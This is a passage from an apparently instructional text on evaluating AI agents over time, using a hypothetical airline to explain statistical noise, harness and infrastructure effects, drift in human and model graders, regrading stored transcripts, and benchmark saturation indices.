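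Rerunning the same 200 tasks avoids most of this problem, because differences in task difficulty cancel out and only the within-task variance remains. The standard error of the change in score between two dates is then √(2σ_w²/(NT)), which is 2.4 points with one trial per task and 1.1 points with five. The airline can estimate the noise in its own scores by running the suite several times in the same week, before anything changes.

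### Computing limits and repaired tasks

The computers that run a test can also affect the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* tested one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. The agent harness and tasks stayed the same, while the limits on computing resources varied across six settings. Under the strictest setting, the system stopped a task as soon as it exceeded its recommended resources, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure errors. Without limits, 0.5% failed for that reason, and the success rate was 6 percentage points higher.

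Up to about three times the recommended level, the extra resources mainly prevented crashes. Errors fell to 2.1%, but the success rate changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Above that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The agent could now use methods that needed a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages, so the test had become easier.

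Such a change may affect some agents more than others. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of standard packages and ran out of memory under tight limits. Others avoided the problem by writing the code for the necessary mathematics themselves. If the airline's test server had less memory in September than in March, the reference agent's score might fall more than that of the agent in service, and the 5-point correction would then be too large.

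The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised scores by 1.54 points. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because models respond more slowly at busy times, but didn't measure this formally. The airline can guard against this variation by alternating trials of the two agents and spreading them over several days. For memory, Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed amount and a higher limit at which the system stops the task. The two should be close enough that scores at one level differ from scores at the other by no more than noise.

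Repairs to tasks can have an even larger effect. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. It lists overly specific instructions, loosely specified graders and outside software that changes after the release as typical defects in such benchmarks. Repairing the tasks raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their ranking (rank correlation 0.958). Someone comparing an agent's old score with its new one could have mistaken the effect of the repairs for a large improvement in the agent.

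The 2026 release notes for Terminal-Bench 4.0 give a useful rule for numbering versions of a test. A change to the tasks, tools or computing limits raises the first number, and everyone has to rerun their agents. A change to the grader raises the second, and regrading the old trials is enough. A change to the documentation raises the third, and old scores remain valid. If the airline followed this rule, it could tell from the version numbers whether its March and September scores were comparable.

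### Changes to the agent harness

A new agent harness counts as a changed agent, even if the model stays the same. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, kept GPT-5.4 fixed and had an AI system revise the harness over ten rounds. The original harness offered only a command line, and the revisions added tools, long-term memory and a check before the agent finished. The pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2 rose from 69.7% to 77.0%.

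The 7.3-point gain probably overestimates the improvement on new tasks. Lin, Liu and colleagues reported the best version from the ten rounds, chosen using the same 89 tasks that gave the final score. Choosing the highest of several noisy scores tends to select a lucky one. On SWE-bench Verified, the new harness passed 75.6% of tasks and the original passed 75.2%, a difference of two tasks out of 500. With three models from other companies, the new harness raised scores on Terminal-Bench 2 by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but these were still the tasks used to develop the harness.

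*Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar procedure on the repaired Terminal-Bench 2.1, using separate tasks to revise the harness and to measure the result. GPT-5.4 scored 72.1% on the 34 final tasks both before and after the revisions, and the average for three models stayed at 63.2%. With so few final tasks, the experiment could have missed a gain of a few points, but it still gives good reason to doubt that all 7.3 points would carry over to new tasks. Gains that an airline makes by tuning its agent on the fixed cohort may also fail to carry over, so it should keep some tasks hidden from its developers.

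Zhang and colleagues ran three models with three agent harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice for each combination. For a given model, changing the harness moved the score by 8.5 to 13.0 points, while changing the model moved the score by only 2.5 to 5.0. The model's effect was small partly because they had chosen models of similar ability.

The models' order also reversed in six of nine comparisons between harnesses. Some of these reversals could easily be chance, because two of the gaps between models were only half a point, or one trial out of 200. A larger study, *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026), compared seven harnesses across ten models and found that no harness was best for every model. With GLM-5.3, the share of tasks completed in full varied by 13.5 points between harnesses.

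The airline should freeze the whole reference agent, including the software around it. If the team updates that software, even to fix a minor bug, a change in the agent's score could come from the update rather than the test.

### New models on fixed questions

An organisation may also want to reuse an old score when a supplier releases a new version of a model. *The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works on three successive generations from each of four lines of chat models: Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. Each model answered the same five sets of 200 questions about truthfulness, fairness and safety. It answered every set under three versions of the prompt, and its score was the average.

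This gave 40 comparisons between one generation and the next. The average change, ignoring direction, was 8.00 points. To judge how much of this could be noise, Fan and colleagues simulated scores for models whose underlying success rate stayed the same across all three generations. The average change in those simulations was 2.22 points.

Of the real changes, 47.5% were declines. Qwen's score on truthfulness rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%. Gemma's score on one fairness test rose from 30.3% to 65.0% in a single generation. Mistral's line was more stable, with scores changing by an average of 3.7 points, not far above the simulated noise.

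The study has several limits, most of which Fan and colleagues set out themselves:

- Four of the five question sets were non-standard versions, and two of these used rules as a stand-in for human judgments.
- The models had at most 12 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to larger models or commercial services.
- The simulation treated scores as independent, although every model answered the same questions. The 2.22 points are a rough guide to noise, and the comparison is not a formal test of significance.
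- The study didn't measure how the results would differ with another 200 questions.

The study shows that models change but provides no evidence that tests decay. The questions stayed fixed while the models differed, as in the top row of the airline's table. The study did not test a frozen model at several dates, so it cannot show whether the test itself shifted. The result supports retesting whenever a supplier releases a materially new version, but Fan and colleagues decline to recommend a fixed interval in months.

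### Pass, fail or inconclusive

Because results are noisy, a single pass mark can force a decision that the evidence doesn't support. Under Bhardwaj's proposal, an agent passes if the whole 95% interval for its pass rate is at or above the required level, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise gets an inconclusive result. Suppose the airline requires 85%. With 45 passes in 50 trials, the Wilson interval is 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. With 180 passes in 200, the lower end is 85.1%, so the agent passes.

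A comparison between two dates or two agents needs a similar rule. In Bhardwaj's version, the new agent fails if the drop is both statistically significant and at least as large as a chosen minimum. It passes if the drop isn't significant and the test had enough trials to detect a drop of that minimum size. Any other result is inconclusive. A pass requires enough trials because a test with very few trials almost never finds a significant drop.

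The number of independent trials needed on each side is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ is the old pass rate and p₂ the lower rate that the team wants to detect. For a one-sided test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, z_α is 1.645. For 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting a real drop of that size, z_β is 1.282. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the calculation is

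n = 2.926² × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.1² ≈ 215.

| Fall from 90% to | Independent trials per side |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 215 |
| 85% | about 745 |
| 86% | about 1,130 |
| 89% | about 16,100 |

Bhardwaj's worked example gives 109 trials for a ten-point drop, but the equation it cites gives about 190. This differs from the 215 above because the equation uses a two-sided test and assumes both agents have the same variance.

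Another problem with the rule is that it will miss a true drop equal to the chosen minimum about half the time, because chance will make the observed drop smaller than the minimum. Running more trials doesn't fix this, so the real power is about 50% instead of 90%. The airline should set the minimum below the drop it wants to detect. For example, it could plan for a ten-point drop but treat any significant drop of at least five points as a failure.

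The team can sometimes stop early by using a sequential test, as Bhardwaj does. The test updates the evidence after each trial and stops once the evidence clearly favours one answer. By the formulas, deciding whether a single agent passes 90% or only 80% of trials, with the same error rates, takes about 54 trials on average. A test with a fixed number of trials would need about 100.

### The airline's four scores

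With one trial per task, the reference agent's fall from 180 passes to 172 is inconclusive. If the airline treats the two runs as independent samples, the standard error of the change is 3.2 points, so a 4-point fall could easily be chance. With 200 trials in each run, the airline would also have only about a 45% chance of detecting a real 5-point drop.

Pairing the results by task gives a more precise answer. Suppose 15 of the tasks that the reference agent passed in March fail in September, and 7 that failed now pass. The other 178 have the same verdict both times, so they provide no evidence of a change. If the agent and the test were unchanged, each of the 22 tasks would be as likely to go from pass to fail as from fail to pass, and a split at least as uneven as 15 to 7 would occur about 13% of the time.

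The same 4-point fall would be much stronger evidence if 8 tasks had changed from pass to fail and none had changed the other way. That would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The airline therefore needs to know how many tasks changed in each direction to interpret the fall.

Suppose 22 tasks also changed verdict for the agent in service, 12 for the better and 10 for the worse. The standard error of each agent's change is roughly the square root of the number of changed verdicts, divided by the number of tasks. For the corrected improvement, the airline adds the two counts:

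SE ≈ √(22 + 22)/200 ≈ 3.3 points.

The 95% interval for the 5-point improvement runs from −1.5 to +11.5. Without pairing, it would run from about −3.6 to +13.6. Both intervals include zero, so one trial per task can't establish that the agent improved.

Suppose instead that the airline ran every task five times for each agent on each date, for a total of 4,000 trials, and got the same four pass rates. The standard error of the correction would shrink to about 1.5 points, and the interval would be roughly +2 to +8 points. The interval for the drop in the reference agent's pass rate would be about 2 to 6 points. The airline could then conclude that the test had become harder and, if the change affected both agents equally, that its own agent had improved.

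Running 43 tasks five times each gives 215 trials, but not 215 independent samples of what customers ask, so repeated trials don't replace varied tasks. Repetition helps here because the airline wants to compare results on the same tasks.

The airline also can't add trials to the March run in September unless it has saved a working copy of the March test, so it should either save one or run enough trials in March.

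The airline can compare the agents with fewer runs if it freezes a copy of the agent in service in March. The frozen copy and the agent that stays in service start out identical, so the gap between them in March is zero by definition. The airline then needs only the September scores to compare them, and the standard error with one trial per task falls from 3.3 to about 2.3 points. To find out whether the test has changed, it still has to compare the frozen copy's September score with its March score.

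### Tasks that change verdict while the total stays the same

A pass rate can stay steady despite large changes in opposite directions. If the ten refund tasks that used to pass now fail and ten flight-change tasks that used to fail now pass, the airline's total is still 180. The total hid the missing cancellation tool in Yadav's experiment in a similar way.

Much of the variation between runs is noise. *AgentLens* (2026) tested the same configuration of GLM-5.1 five times on 32 combinations of scenario and simulated user. The overall quality score was very stable, with a mean of 67.28 out of 100 and a standard deviation of 0.94. But 16 of the combinations passed the formal checks in some runs and failed them in others. Of the rest, 15 passed every time and one failed every time.

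The airline therefore needs to know how many verdicts will differ between two runs when nothing has changed. In the example with 60 inconsistent tasks, two runs under identical conditions would differ on about 22 tasks, and usually on between 15 and 30. If the March and September runs differed on 40, something had probably changed, even if the total was 180 both times. For each of bookings, changes and refunds, the airline should report how many tasks went from pass to fail and how many went from fail to pass.

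It also needs to keep the verdict of every trial. Fan and colleagues stored only the number of correct answers for each model and question set, so nobody can tell from their published results how many answers changed from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right.

Repeated trials make it easier to find the tasks that really changed. A drop from four passes out of five to three is probably noise, but a drop from five to none is much more suspicious. The chance that even one of the airline's 60 inconsistent tasks would drop that far by luck is about 1.4%. Someone should read the transcripts of such a task from both dates, starting with the reference agent's. If the agent received different flight data or ran out of time, the testing environment has changed. If it did the same work and got the same outcome but a different verdict, the grader has changed.

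## Checking whether human and automated graders have shifted

A pass rate can move while the agent does exactly the same work as before, because the grader has changed or no longer suits what it is grading. This can happen in four ways:

- People raise their standards. A reviewer who accepted a clumsy but correct reply in March may reject it in September, after reading many better ones.
- A supplier updates the model used as a grader, and the new version is stricter or more lenient.
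- Graders reinterpret the written criteria. "Explains the refund clearly" may come to require the date on which the money will arrive, although nobody has edited the text.
- Agents produce new kinds of answer. If a new agent offers vouchers in place of refunds, a grader that nobody has checked on vouchers may pass them all.

### Rising standards on Chatbot Arena

The largest study of changing human standards, *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026), analysed 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models. A visitor writes a prompt, reads answers from two models whose names are hidden until after the vote, and votes that one is better, that they tie or that both are bad. The researchers kept only votes on pairs of models with fixed versions, which left 106 models in 2,231 pairs.

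For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes both early and late in the period, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The ranking was steady in 2024, when visitors cast 92% of the votes, although the share of "Both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. Among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model won about two-thirds of the time, and that rate had a trend of 0.00 points a month (standard error 0.13). The ranking was less steady in 2023, when there were far fewer votes.

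Chen and colleagues tested several other explanations:

- **Prompts.** Visitors might have started asking harder questions. After adjusting for language, code, maths and seven labels of difficulty, the rise was still 1.63 points a month. On easy English prompts without follow-up questions, it was 1.30.
- **Voters.** Sceptics might have replaced early enthusiasts. But the same voters became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and by 2.30 when they judged the same pair again. Newcomers' first votes were also harsher the later they arrived, by 1.25 points a month.
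- **Interface.** The code of the voting page changed 56 times. Within the periods between changes, the rise was 1.03 points a month.
- **Hidden changes to the models.** A company could alter how it runs a supposedly fixed model. Among models whose answers kept a stable length, the rise was 1.16 points a month.

Of 18 frozen models with enough votes, 17 showed a significant rise in "both are bad" votes, and the average trend was 1.40 points a month. Someone who tracked each model separately would have concluded that nearly all of them were getting worse. Chen and colleagues then corrected each model's results by subtracting the monthly changes on pairs that didn't include that model, much as the airline corrected its scores with a frozen reference agent. This reduced the average trend to 0.19 points a month.

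This subtraction removes anything that affects all models alike, including harder prompts, so its success doesn't prove that people changed. The other checks support the view that they did, but have limits. The data contain no prompt text, so the researchers couldn't compare verdicts on identical questions. Each "voter" is a network address, which several people may share. It's also unclear from the votes whether people demanded more or noticed more flaws. Finally, the models on the site improved at an almost constant rate, so the study can't separate the effect of seeing better models from that of anything else that grew over the same months.

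It also covers only one website, whose visitors chose to compare chatbots and judged answers to their own questions. An airline's reviewers, who apply a written policy, may drift more slowly or not at all, so the airline has to measure this itself.

### New versions of grading models

A grading model can shift much more abruptly than human graders do. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had several models review the same submissions to a scientific conference. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share rated acceptable fell by 52 percentage points between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.5, which were released seven months apart. On 60 papers, it fell by 53 points between two versions of Gemini.

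The newer version of Opus was stricter than human reviewers, so its lower acceptance rate was not simply a gain in accuracy. On a smaller sample, human reviewers favoured acceptance in 31% of their reviews, compared with 82% for the older version and 12% for the newer one. Clearer instructions didn't help. When Guo's prompt stated an acceptance rate of about 30%, the older version accepted 92% of the papers and the newer one still accepted 12%.

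Guo also removed the scores from the two versions' written critiques and had both versions rate them. The acceptance rate was 35 points lower for the newer version's critiques. Much of the shift therefore came from the flaws the newer version found and how it described them.

Newer graders can be stricter or more lenient than the ones they replace. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Brazilian exam essays, marked from 0 to 1,000. Three of the newer models lowered the average mark, by 19, 71 and 133 points, and two raised it, by 45 and 125. Keeping the same version only postpones the problem, because suppliers retire old models. Sunkavalli lost access to one partway through the study.

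Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, distinguish three kinds of change, which need different remedies:

| What changes | Example from research proposals | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the level of the scores | Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 | Adjust the scores or the pass mark |
| The order of the items | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Regrade everything, or keep the old version |
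| The ability to tell items apart | Mistral-Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Do not use the new version |

People can easily miss the third kind if they read only the grader's comments. Mistral-Small 3.2 wrote specific remarks about each proposal, then gave them all the same score.

Zhang and Yang could usually identify the kind of change with about 200 grading calls on stored items, but a small set can understate how large the change is. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 placed 12.5% of the stored items on opposite sides of a cut-off, compared with 33% of a larger pool.

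### Reinterpreted criteria and unfamiliar answers

*RubricCraft* (2026) describes an earlier finding, known as criteria drift, that people need criteria to grade answers, but grading the answers leads them to change the criteria. For example, an airline's reviewers might realise that a refund message needs a date only after reading several without one.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes measuring drift as one minus the correlation between a criterion's current and original scores on a fixed set of answers. But if a grader now gives every answer one point less, the correlation is still perfect and the measured drift is zero, even though many answers may have dropped below the pass mark, so the airline should also count changed verdicts.

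A grader can also become less accurate without changing. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained graders on answers from older, weaker models and had them pick the correct answer from each pair. On hard maths problems, every grader did worse when the answers came from newer, stronger models. Retraining the graders on the newer answers helped.

Old validation results may therefore not carry over to new agents. The verdicts of the grader for WebVoyager, a benchmark of web tasks, once matched people's 85.3% of the time. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) found that the grader wrongly passed at least 45% of failures on a newer set of transcripts. The two results used different transcripts and different underlying models, so they don't measure how much the grader decayed, but they give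 the airline a reason to repeat its own check.

### Keeping a stored set of transcripts

A frozen reference agent can show that something in the test has changed. To find out whether it was the grader, the airline needs finished transcripts with agreed verdicts, because later changes to the agent, the simulated customer or the flight database can't alter those transcripts.

1. **Collect successes and failures.** The airline could store 100 of each, covering every kind of request and including borderline and severe cases. An ordinary run of 200 tasks produces only about 20 failures, so it would have to collect failures from several runs or from planted faults.
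2. **Agree on the verdicts.** At least two people should judge each transcript separately, using the final database as well as the conversation, and then settle their disagreements. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), pairs of people agreed on 88.4% of verdicts before discussing the rest. Transcripts from broken tasks, or with too little evidence for a verdict, should not count towards the error rates.
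3. **Regrade them blind at set intervals.** Human reviewers and grading models should not see the agreed verdict, the date or the version of the agent. Mixing the stored transcripts with new ones makes it harder for reviewers to treat them differently.
4. **Report two error rates.** The false-pass rate is the share of agreed failures that the grader passes. The false-failure rate is the share of agreed successes that it fails.
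5. **Regrade whenever the grader changes.** Before switching to a new model, prompt or pass mark, the airline should run the old and new graders on the stored set. It should also regrade the transcripts from earlier test runs, so that the scores it compares come from the same grader.

Separate error rates matter because graders can be wrong in opposite directions. In *AgentRewardBench* (2025), experts judged that an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet had completed 55.1% of the tasks in one web benchmark. The figure was 64.1% with a GPT-4o grader and 30.8% under the benchmark's own rules.

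A grader's error rates also depend on the denominators used. For *CUA-Universe* (2026), people rechecked 480 transcripts that a grader had accepted and 480 that it had rejected. Five of the accepted ones were only partial successes, and 25 of the rejected ones were full successes. These error rates are shares of the grader's verdicts, so they can change when the agent improves even if the grader stays the same. The share of agreed successes that the grader rejects and the share of agreed failures that it accepts are easier to compare over time.

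In Sunkavalli's study, 20 regraded essays were usually enough to detect four of the five version changes, but the smallest change needed about 100. The airline will probably need more transcripts than this, because pass-or-fail verdicts carry less information than marks out of 1,000.

Repeated checks with an ordinary significance test cause false alarms. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) simulated a team that ran such a test after every regrading, and the test raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li's alternative is a sequential test that limits the chance of any false alarm over the whole period. With 200 stored items and one regrading for every five new items, it detected a real version change in all 60 runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 stored items and one regrading for every 20 new items, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each. A team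 that regrades only a few times a year can instead fix the dates in advance and use a stricter threshold.

The agreed verdicts can also be wrong or go out of date. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that errors in human labels distort the grader's measured error rates. If reviewers in September reject a reply that they accepted in March, the airline should find out why. If the old verdict was wrong, the airline should correct it and recalculate the results for both dates. If customers now reasonably expect more, it should record the new standard and report scores under both standards, as Chen and colleagues recommend.

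### A regrading that reveals a hidden decline

Suppose the airline's agent passes 90% of the 200 tasks in March and again in September. On both dates, the grader also regrades the 200 stored transcripts:

| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed successes that the grader failed | 2 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Agreed failures that the grader passed | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Agent's reported pass rate | 90% | 90% |
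| Agent's corrected success rate | 91% | 86% |

The last row uses a correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend. If s is the true success rate, f the false-failure rate and g the false-pass rate, the grader should report

reported rate = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g.

The first term is the successes that the grader passes, and the second is the failures that it passes by mistake. Solving for s gives

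s = (reported rate − g) / (1 − f − g).

For March this is (0.90 − 0.10)/0.88 ≈ 91%, and for September it is (0.90 − 0.40)/0.58 ≈ 86%.

Out of 200 trials, the agent's successes fell from about 182 to 172. False passes rose from about 2 to 11, while false failures stayed at 3 or 4, so the grader still reported 180 passes. The false-pass rate quadrupled, but because most trials are successes, this added only about nine wrong verdicts. The grader's overall accuracy would have fallen only from about 97% to 93%, which a team might not have thought worth investigating.

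The grader has clearly changed, since a jump from 10 to 40 on the same 100 transcripts is far too large to be chance. The agent's decline is less certain. The formula of Lee and colleagues gives standard errors of about 2.8 and 4.4 points for the corrected rates, so a fall of 5 points could still be noise. The correction also assumes that the grader misses current failures as often as stored ones. If the agent has started failing in a new way, such as offering worthless vouchers, the true decline could be larger.

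The airline should therefore have people grade all 400 transcripts from the two runs, in mixed order and without dates. This removes the uncertainty in the correction but not the ordinary variation between runs. The airline should also add some of the September failures to the stored set, and report the grader's errors separately for old and new transcripts.

### Absolute verdicts and side-by-side comparison

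A grader can give an absolute verdict by judging one transcript against a standard, or compare two agents' work on the same task and pick the better one. If the grader becomes stricter towards both agents by the same amount, its choice between them need not change, which fits the level ranking on Chatbot Arena in 2024.

Comparing answers can also be more consistent than scoring them one at a time. In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a single grading model reached a reliability of 0.93 (out of 1) by comparing answers on 24 items. When models scored answers individually, reliability levelled off between 0.60 and 0.80, however many items they graded.

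But comparing two answers introduces other errors. In the same study, the bias from the order of the answers was 1.23 times as large as the typical difference between the systems. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that even one of its stronger graders changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the answers were swapped. The airline should run every comparison in both orders and count a tie if the verdicts conflict.

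Irrelevant features can also sway a comparison. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, added features that graders tend to like but that don't improve an answer. These reversed about 35% of side-by-side preferences but changed only 9% of absolute scores. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that graders forced to choose often named a winner even when their own scores were almost equal.

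A new grader can change rankings too. In Guo's study, the rankings from two versions of Opus had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for two runs of the same version. In Zhang and Yang's study, changing the version replaced 37% to 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Both studies ranked items that the models had assessed one at a time, so rankings from side-by-side comparisons may be more stable.

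Even a stable comparison can't show whether an agent is good enough. The airline's new agent may beat the old one in 70% of comparisons and still fall below the 85% pass rate the airline requires. If both agents leave a child stranded at an airport, graders may prefer the one that apologises more politely. If two agents get worse together, the result of comparing them may not change.

The airline can use comparisons to choose between candidates, but it needs absolute verdicts to decide whether the winner is fit for release. Reviewers can record both by picking the better transcript and then marking each one as acceptable or not. The airline could also compare new transcripts with a stored one that only just meets the standard, though people would first have to agree that the stored one is good enough.

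## Detecting when a test set no longer separates good agents from worse ones

Suppose the last five agents the airline tried all passed between 93% and 95% of the 200 tasks. The grader and the test server are working as before, but the scores no longer help the airline choose between agents. A high, flat score can have several causes, and each calls for a different response.

| Reason | Check | Result that points to this reason | Response |
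|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty tasks set a false ceiling | Have a competent employee attempt the tasks that every agent fails | The employee fails too, or the grader rejects correct work | Repair the tasks |
| Answers have leaked into training | Give the agents fresh tasks of the same kind and difficulty | Scores drop, even with a plain agent harness that nobody has tuned | Replace the tasks |
| Developers have tuned to the test | Run old and fresh tasks with the tuned agent harness and a plain one | Tuning helps on the old tasks but not on the fresh ones | Hide some tasks from developers |
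| The tasks are too easy | Give the agents harder tasks from real use | Some agents pass and others fail | Add harder tasks |
| The agents have mastered the job | Run all of these checks | The agents also pass the fresh tasks and the harder ones | Keep the tasks to catch later faults |

The first check takes the least work because it involves only a few tasks. If 10 of the 200 tasks are impossible to pass, the real maximum is 95%, and agents scoring 93% to 95% are already at or near it. An agent that scores above 95% must have exploited the grader or known the expected answers. SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark that OpenAI has stopped using, had more than one of these problems. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's findings that some of the benchmark's graders rejected correct repairs and that scores increasingly reflected whether a model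 had seen the projects in training.

Leakage and tuning are harder to tell apart. Testing the model in a plain agent harness helps because a leaked answer is in the model, whereas a developer's adjustments are usually in the prompts and tools. But a supplier can also train a model on many tasks in the same format as the test. That model might pass fresh tasks in the same format but fail when the same job arrives as, for example, a long e-mail instead of a chat. The airline should therefore vary the format of some of its fresh tasks.

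### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated, and the scores of better models may spread out again later. The definition does not include human performance, because models that all outperform people may still differ from one another. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) also point out in *EvalSafetyGap* that no particular score marks the start of saturation.

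The index compares the best model's score, s₁, with the fifth best, s₅:

SE = √((s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅))/n_eff)

R = (s₁ − s₅)/SE

index = exp(−R²).

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores, and n_eff is the effective number of tasks. The index is 1 when the two scores are identical, and it approaches 0 as the gap grows relative to the noise. Akhtar and colleagues call the index very high at 0.9 or above, high from 0.7 to 0.9, moderate from 0.3 to 0.7, low from 0.01 to 0.3, and very low below 0.01.

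By default, n_eff is the square root of the number of tasks. The benchmarks in the study ranged from a few dozen tasks to several hundred thousand, and with the full numbers the largest would nearly always have looked unsaturated. This choice has a large effect on the result. If five agents take 400 tasks, and the best scores 94% and the fifth 92%, the two versions are:

| | Default | Full sample size |
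|---|---|---|
| n_eff | 20 | 400 |
| Standard error of the gap | 8.1 points | 1.8 points |
| R | 0.25 | 1.11 |
| Index | 0.94 (very high) | 0.29 (low) |

The label changes from "very high" to "low", although the scores are the same. The "low" label still covers many tests that fail to separate the top agents, because telling two agents apart at the 95% level requires R to exceed 1.96, which corresponds to an index below exp(−1.96²), or about 0.02. Even five equally good agents would typically get an index of about 0.07 with the full sample size, because the best and worst of five scores usually differ somewhat by luck.

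Akhtar and colleagues give worked values for five benchmarks. The last two columns of this table recalculate them with the full number of tasks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Gap between first and fifth | Default index | Index with full sample size | Separable at 95%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.1 points | 0.99 | 0.70 | No |
| Math-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 | No |
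| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 | Yes |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 | Yes |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 | Yes |

When Akhtar and colleagues used the full sample size, only 18.3% of the 60 benchmarks kept the same label. LiveCodeBench, for example, went from highly saturated to clearly able to separate the first model from the fifth. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The index is therefore reasonable for ranking benchmarks by how compressed their scores are, but its labels are a poor basis for deciding whether to replace a benchmark.

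The formula also leaves out the definition's second condition, that scores are close to the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, even though the top models scored only about 79% on it. Akhtar and colleagues describe LiveBench as a case of stagnation.

An airline with its own results can make a better comparison by pairing them task by task, as it did for the two runs of its reference agent. Published comparisons often don't check whether a difference could be due to chance. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

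### What happened to 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues chose 60 text-based benchmarks, mostly from the reports that major developers publish with their models. On the default index, 29 were highly or very highly saturated, 14 of them very highly. Scores on some of these may have stopped improving before reaching the ceiling.

The study also tested which features of a benchmark were associated with saturation. In a regression that included all the features, age and the number of tasks were the most consistent predictors. The link with the number of tasks comes partly from the index's formula, because for a given gap in scores, more tasks mean a smaller standard error and a lower index. A larger test set gives a more precise comparison, but the study doesn't show that scores on larger sets stay spread out for longer.

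The evidence that older benchmarks are more often saturated is also modest. Of the benchmarks released in the previous 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those older than 60 months, but this raw trend was not statistically significant. The figure for newer benchmarks may matter more to someone planning a test, because many of them were saturated within two years of release.

The study found no clear advantage for private test sets over public ones, but it included only four private ones. If two of the four were saturated, the 95% interval for the share of all private test sets that are saturated would run from 15% to 85%, so the study could easily have missed a large protective effect. The airline still has good reason to keep its tasks private, because secrecy makes leakage less likely, but it shouldn't expect secrecy to stop easy tasks from becoming easier as agents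 improve.

Several other apparent safeguards made little difference:

- Benchmarks with open-ended answers were about as saturated as those with multiple-choice answers.
- Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average.
- Benchmarks that avoided templates did not differ significantly from those that used them.

Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. This finding is more promising, but the groups differed enough in age to make the comparison uncertain. Only a few of the 60 benchmarks tested agents, and the study relied on public leaderboards, which can omit new models.

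### Whether popularity belongs in a measure of health

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Health Index*, take a broader approach. They rated 158 benchmarks using the results that developers reported for 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Their index combines three scores between 0 and 1:

- Discrimination measures how far apart the models are. It combines the share of model pairs whose scores differ by more than 2% of the observed range with the distance between the 10th and 90th percentiles.
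- Anti-saturation measures the room left for improvement. It is mostly one minus the average score, with stronger models counting for more. One-fifth of it comes from projecting the average score 30 days ahead.
- Impact measures how widely developers use the benchmark. It is the square root of the share of models with a reported result, again with stronger models counting for more.

To rate a benchmark, Zhu and colleagues judge each model's strength by its win rate on all the other benchmarks, so that the benchmark doesn't influence its own rating. A formula then weights the three scores, giving more weight to those that vary more across benchmarks and overlap less with the other two. The weights are all close to a third, at 33% for discrimination, 36% for anti-saturation and 32% for impact after rounding.

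Impact can dominate the ranking. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, and HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, show how:

| | Discrimination | Anti-saturation | Impact | Index | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 16th |
| HumanEval | 0.55 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 113th |

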